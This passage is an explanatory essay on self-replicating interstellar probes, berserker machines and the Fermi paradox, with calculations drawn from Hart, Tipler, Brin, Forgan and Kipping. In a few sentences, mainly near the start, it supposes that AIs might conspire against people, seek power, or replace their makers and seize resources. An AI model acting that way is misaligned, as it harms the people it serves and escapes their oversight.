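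He also thinks AIs with different worldviews would be less likely to conspire against people, because they might be as alien to one another as they are to humans. In the 2020 episode, he adds that a power-hungry AI might rather ally with humanity than with a rival machine.

Giving machines varied minds conflicts with exact copying, which protects against mutation by making every machine the same. Arthur partly avoids the conflict by separating automation from intelligence. He says factories making standard products have less need for varied minds and can use smart automation instead of AI. By the same logic, simple replicators could all follow one fixed blueprint while a variety of AIs supervised them. An interstellar probe would need both automation and intelligence, because it must copy itself reliably and make decisions far from home.

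Suppose each newly designed mind has a 1% chance of being dangerous (the example is not Arthur's). If engineers make 100 identical copies of one mind, there is a 99% chance that all are safe and a 1% chance that all are dangerous. If they instead design 100 minds independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one is dangerous but almost no chance that all are.

Variety among replicators is safer only if the others can stop a dangerous one. They might manage this on a single planet, but if the probes are light-years apart, the nearest neighbour might not learn of the danger for years, and by then the dangerous probe could have begun copying itself.

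## Could runaway machines explain why we see no aliens?

If a probe can go out of control before its nearest neighbour detects it, other civilizations have had billions of years to release one. In his episodes on the Fermi paradox, Isaac Arthur asks whether such machines have silenced other civilizations in the galaxy. But self-replicating probes are also the basis of a well-known argument that those civilizations never existed.

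### The argument from missing probes

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation that no beings from outer space are on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He imagined a civilization that sends ships to the nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light and founds colonies that later send out more ships. If the colonies didn't pause between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If they paused for as long as each voyage took, the crossing would take roughly twice as long. Hart concluded that any civilization that set out more than 2 million years ago would have had ample time to reach us.

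The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, which is 5,000 periods of 2 million years. If nobody has had time to arrive, the first starfaring species took nearly all 5,000 periods to appear, and humans followed within one more period. Hart thought this far too great a coincidence.

Hart was thinking of living colonists and mentioned robots in only one sentence, as *The Fermi Paradox Is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) points out. Frank Tipler based his argument on self-replicating probes. He estimated that they would spread across the galaxy in 300 million years, much longer than Hart's estimate, mainly because his probes are slower. In a letter printed in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), the radio astronomer Frank Drake gives their speed as 100 kilometres per second. At that speed, a probe needs about 3,000 years per light-year, or 300 million years to cross a galaxy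 100,000 light-years wide, which is still only 3% of the galaxy's age. Tipler also extended Hart's conclusion from the galaxy to the whole universe.

Drake objected that Tipler treated the possible as inevitable. He estimated that launching one probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 10^22 joules, as much energy as the United States produced in a century. He thought a civilization would rather use that energy to improve its own planet. But the Sun gives off that much energy in about 26 millionths of a second, so a society that collected even a small part of its star's output could easily power the launch.

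### Would everyone refuse to build them?

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. They called his approach "solipsist" because it made humanity the only technological species. They also thought he had overlooked how dangerous his probes would be. If the probes multiplied exponentially, the descendants of a single one could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies within 2 million years, according to *Cosmological thinking* (2010). Sagan and Newman concluded that any species intelligent enough to build such a machine would also be wise enough to avoid building it.

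Their figure does not require fast replication. Probes descended from a single 1,000-tonne machine would reach 10^41 kg, roughly the mass of the galaxy's stars and gas, after about 116 doublings. Over 2 million years, that is one doubling every 17,000 years (the calculation is not theirs). Travel between stars would become the main limit long before they reached that mass.

Their reply is weak because it requires everyone to be prudent. Hart had already raised this objection to all explanations that rely on what aliens choose to do, since each must hold for every species at every stage of its history. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, added that the members of a civilization do not all act together. Once its technology is advanced enough, a few individuals could build a fleet illegally.

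Suppose the galaxy has had 10,000 civilizations, each with a 99.9% chance of never releasing a replicator. The chance that none of them released one is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

Different kinds of civilization might stay at home for different reasons. Ellery replies to this suggestion in *The Prospect of von Neumann Probes* that the reasons together would still have to cover every civilization, now and in the future. For practical purposes, that is the same as saying that the aliens do not exist.

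One civilization could also impose its caution on the rest, whether or not they agreed. In *The Fermi Paradox: The Cronus Scenarios* (2024), Arthur asks what would follow if a civilization decided that interstellar travel was too dangerous to allow. To enforce a ban, it would need a presence throughout the galaxy. If it used self-replicating machines to destroy anyone who disobeyed, those machines would be berserkers.

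### Brin's deadly probes

The physicist and novelist David Brin set out the berserker hypothesis in *The 'Great Silence'* (Brin, 1983), a survey of explanations for the silence. He judged each one partly by a principle he called non-exclusiveness: civilizations will behave in varied ways unless something forces them to conform. "Deadly probes" would be such a force. One civilization in 10,000 might be paranoid or hate outsiders, and send out self-replicating machines to destroy everyone else. Intelligent life could then be common and eager to travel, yet we would hear nothing because each species would die soon after it discovered radio.

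Brin's argument requires only the rare exception that undermines Sagan and Newman's. Science Frontiers quotes his conclusion that the explanations that best fit both the observations and non-exclusiveness are depressing. Besides deadly probes, he named "ecological holocaust", in which waves of settlers ruin the worlds they occupy.

Brin also considers a civilization that releases berserkers by accident in *Xenology*, a popular account of the same questions. If Arthur is right that engineers can almost eliminate mutation, careful builders would rarely release berserkers through copying errors. Most berserkers would then come from malice, careless engineering or a badly chosen goal.

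### What does Arthur think of the idea?

Arthur's subtitle for SFIA's *Berserker Aliens* describes how deadly the answer would be if it were true, not how likely it is. His description of *The Fermi Paradox & Zombie AI* (2025) also raises a possibility without saying whether he thinks it is true.

In *5 Fermi Paradox Explanations I Love, 7 That Fall Flat*, released on 31 May 2025, Arthur promises five explanations that make sense to him and seven that sound good but fail under closer scrutiny. Berserkers and zombie AI share an 80-second chapter near the end, while the idea that space is too big gets more than three and a half minutes. Neither the description nor the chapter titles show which explanations belong to which group, and counting the chapters doesn't help because 13 follow the introduction and the title mentions 12 explanations. The episode's published outline is therefore no evidence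 that Arthur accepts or rejects the berserker hypothesis.

### The Dyson dilemma

A civilization that wants more energy can surround its star with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere or swarm. Arthur asks why, if older civilizations exist, we still see stars that nobody has enclosed. He calls this the Dyson dilemma.

Enclosing a star would not hide it, because the energy the collectors use must leave as heat. A shell as far from a Sun-like star as the Earth is from the Sun would settle at about 120°C and glow in the infrared. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) describes a search of 100,000 galaxies for such waste heat, using data from NASA's WISE space telescope. The astronomers found no galaxy where collectors had clearly captured all the starlight.

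The dilemma applies to runaway machines as well as to the civilizations that made them. A nuclear war might leave only ruins, but an AI that replaced its makers would still need energy and materials, and a hegemonizing swarm would take all it could get. If we should expect old civilizations to have enclosed the stars, we should expect the same of the machines that destroyed them. This conclusion extends Arthur's dilemma, but he does not draw it in the descriptions of his berserker and zombie AI episodes.

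Grey goo largely avoids the problem because it would stay on the planet where it began. But it could explain why we see no aliens only if it or some other disaster destroyed every civilization before any spread to other stars.

### Could the machines be hidden or switched off?

Machines might exist without enclosing stars. Arthur raises the possibility of hidden machines in the zombie AI episode and again in *Ancient Machine Monitors*, about machines that guard planets, civilizations or secrets. Astronomers have hardly begun to look for them. In the early 1980s, Robert Freitas searched the Lagrange points, where a probe could stay near the Earth and Moon using little fuel, and found nothing. Centauri Dreams suggests that AI models that have identified human-made debris in images of the Moon might also find alien artefacts there.

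Freitas argued that the lack of evidence rules out only civilizations with greedy, highly visible technology. That is fair, but hidden machines would not explain why we see no civilizations unless the machines also destroyed civilizations or kept them from spreading. The machines would also have to stay inconspicuous for billions of years. Arthur's near-perfect copying would help, since no line of descendants would mutate into something greedier, but it would not ensure that every designer chose a discreet machine.

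Machines could also shut down. Ellery has proposed a counter that would corrupt a probe's memory after a set number of generations. It is based on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide. Kowald's deteriorating probes would stop without such a device. However, machines that have stopped cannot suppress new civilizations. If berserkers had stopped a billion years ago, later species would have had plenty of time to fill the galaxy. If they stopped only recently, the explanation requires the same sort of coincidence that Hart rejected.

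### Hunters that do not settle

Berserkers that kill without settling are much harder to rule out. They would need only enough material to maintain themselves, travel and attack, so they could leave almost every star untouched.

A rough calculation shows how few it would take. A hunter at distance d hears a new civilization's radio signals after d/c years, where d is in light-years and c is the speed of light (one light-year per year). It then travels at speed v:

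time to arrive = d/c + d/v

A broadcast takes one year to cross each light-year to a base, and hunters travelling at a tenth of the speed of light take ten years to cross it back, for a total of 11 years per light-year. To reach every new civilization within 500 years of its first broadcasts, the hunters need a base within about 45 light-years of every star. In our part of the galaxy, a sphere of that radius holds about 1,600 stars. Around 60 million bases could cover a galaxy of 10^11 stars, with a few more to fill the gaps between spheres. Astronomers would have little chance of noticing the bases.

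By the same formula, our own survival proves little. People have been broadcasting for roughly a century, so a hunter travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have reached us by now only from within about 9 light-years, and one travelling close to the speed of light from within about 50. We can rule out a prompt attacker in our own Solar System, but not one 45 light-years away. One post in *low profile*, a 1996 mailing-list discussion, describes a tiny probe that has waited here for hundreds of millions of years with orders to hide, observe and quietly remove any threat. According to the post, humanity has already passed the first checkpoint by developing radio.

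In the same discussion, the economist Robin Hanson considered the possibility that life is all around us but "trying to play dead". He thought the problem deserved a simulation based on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong later applied game theory to deadly probes in "Hunters in the Dark". Staying silent makes sense for a civilization that knows about such probes, but a new civilization starts broadcasting before it has any reason to suspect they exist. If civilizations are common, some should be at that early stage now. Whether we would hear them depends on how close they are and how long they last.

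Hunters would also have to catch nearly every civilization, because a single one that escaped and spread could become visible across the galaxy. The hunters' own makers must have died out or chosen never to expand, because otherwise we should see them.

### Why is there still life on Earth?

Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen made by living things for more than 2 billion years, and a distant observer with a good enough telescope could detect it. In that time, Tipler's slow probes could have crossed the galaxy about seven times, and Hart's ships about 3,000 times.

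A berserker sent to prevent future rivals would have strong reason to attack early, since microbes cannot hide, flee or fight back. The survival of life on Earth is therefore strong evidence against machines that destroy all life they find. It is much weaker evidence against Brin's version, in which radio triggers the attack. Such a probe could watch a living planet for a billion years without attacking. Its makers would be taking a risk, because a civilization might use only tightly focused communications or spread to other planets before the probes arrived.

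Brin considered whether aliens had caused some of Earth's mass extinctions, but thought this only faintly possible. Each extinction left survivors from which complex life recovered. A berserker built to destroy life should have returned to kill those survivors.

### Could probes keep each other in check?

Another proposal is that replicators exist but cannibalize one another. Three readers of Physics Today suggested in the 1982 letters that probes would eventually lose the ability to recognize their own kind and start taking parts from other probes, which are a richer and more convenient source than rock.

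Forgan tested this idea with a model from ecology. His predators hunt other probes, not civilizations, so the model does not test Brin's hypothesis. He placed 500 stars in a ring around the galactic centre, linked neighbouring stars, and let both kinds of probe travel between them. Leaving out travel, his equations for each star are:

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = cRP − mP

R and P are the numbers of prey and predators, in thousands. Prey multiply at rate g until they approach K, the most the system can support. The other letters set how fast predators eat prey (a), multiply by eating them (c) and die (m).

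In one of Forgan's main runs, g = 0.6, a = 1.33, c = 1, m = 1 and K = 20. The populations stop changing when R = m/c = 1 and P = (g/a)(1 − R/K) ≈ 0.43. Each star then has about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. The predators keep the prey 95% below the 20,000 each star could support, but more than a thousand probes remain around every star. These totals are calculated from his equations and ignore travel. When conditions varied between stars, Forgan found that the numbers sometimes kept rising and falling, but large populations survived. He called the proposal weak at best and in effect no solution.

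His predators starve without prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought this unrealistic, because a mutated probe could probably still mine asteroids. When they let the predators mine too, the predators drove the original probes to extinction and then multiplied about as fast as the originals would have. A mutation that creates predators therefore doesn't stop probes from filling the galaxy.

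Chen and colleagues also found a design that might limit the population. If a probe's ability to gather materials depends on its ability to recognize its own kind, one mutation might damage both abilities and produce a predator that can eat only the original probes. The populations would then rise and fall in cycles or level off. The researchers advise builders against this design because they want the probes to spread. Someone more worried about runaway growth might prefer it, but it would work only if exactly the right mutation occurred.

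### How few replicators would fill the universe?

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) extended the argument from one galaxy to all of them. His model depends only on how often replicators arise in each galaxy, how fast they spread and how early they could have started. Each outbreak grows as a sphere, and the expansion of the universe slows it. He assumes that no new observers can arise in a region once the replicators reach it.

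Kipping set the start time at 4.5 billion years, the time Earth took to produce a technological species. His more cautious start time adds 2.8 billion years, because astronomers have found rocky planets that formed when the universe was about that old. The table shows how rare outbreaks could be and still fill half the universe by today.

| Speed of spread | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Outbreaks needed |
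|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| nearly c | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

The middle row amounts to one outbreak for every 100 quadrillion (10^17) stars. If probes travel ten times as fast, outbreaks can be a thousand times rarer and still fill the same fraction of the universe, because the volume each outbreak reaches grows with the cube of probe speed. The filled fraction is f = 1 − e^(−X), where X is proportional to the number of outbreaks. The universe is half full at X = 0.69 and 99.9% full at X = 6.9, so going from half full to almost full takes only ten times as many outbreaks.

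This makes the "one exception" objection much stronger, but it does not prove that replicators are rare. Observers can exist only where the replicators have not arrived, so we would find ourselves in an untouched region even if 99.9% of the universe were full of them. Kipping accepts that we may therefore learn little from our existence alone.

Kipping also tries a different rule, the self-indication assumption, which favours theories that predict more observers like us. If outbreaks become more common as civilizations do, a universe with very few outbreaks has few observers, but too many outbreaks leave no room for observers. The number of observers peaks when replicators have filled about 63% of the universe. Kipping presents this as a rough guide, and philosophers disagree about which rule to use.

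Kipping makes no assumption about how the filled regions would look, though we might expect to see them. If replicators visibly changed the stars and spread at a tenth of the speed of light from 100 million light-years away, we could watch them coming for about 900 million years, ignoring cosmic expansion. At 99% of light speed, we would have only about a million years' warning. Fast replicators could therefore fill much of the universe while few civilizations ever saw them.

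Even so, replicators that leave no room for observers would not explain why our own galaxy is quiet. They cannot have reached the Milky Way, because we are here. At one outbreak per million galaxies, Kipping's figures imply one in each cube of space about 1.5 billion light-years across. The silence nearby must have another cause. Civilizations may be rare or reluctant to spread, or hunting machines may let life develop until it discovers radio.
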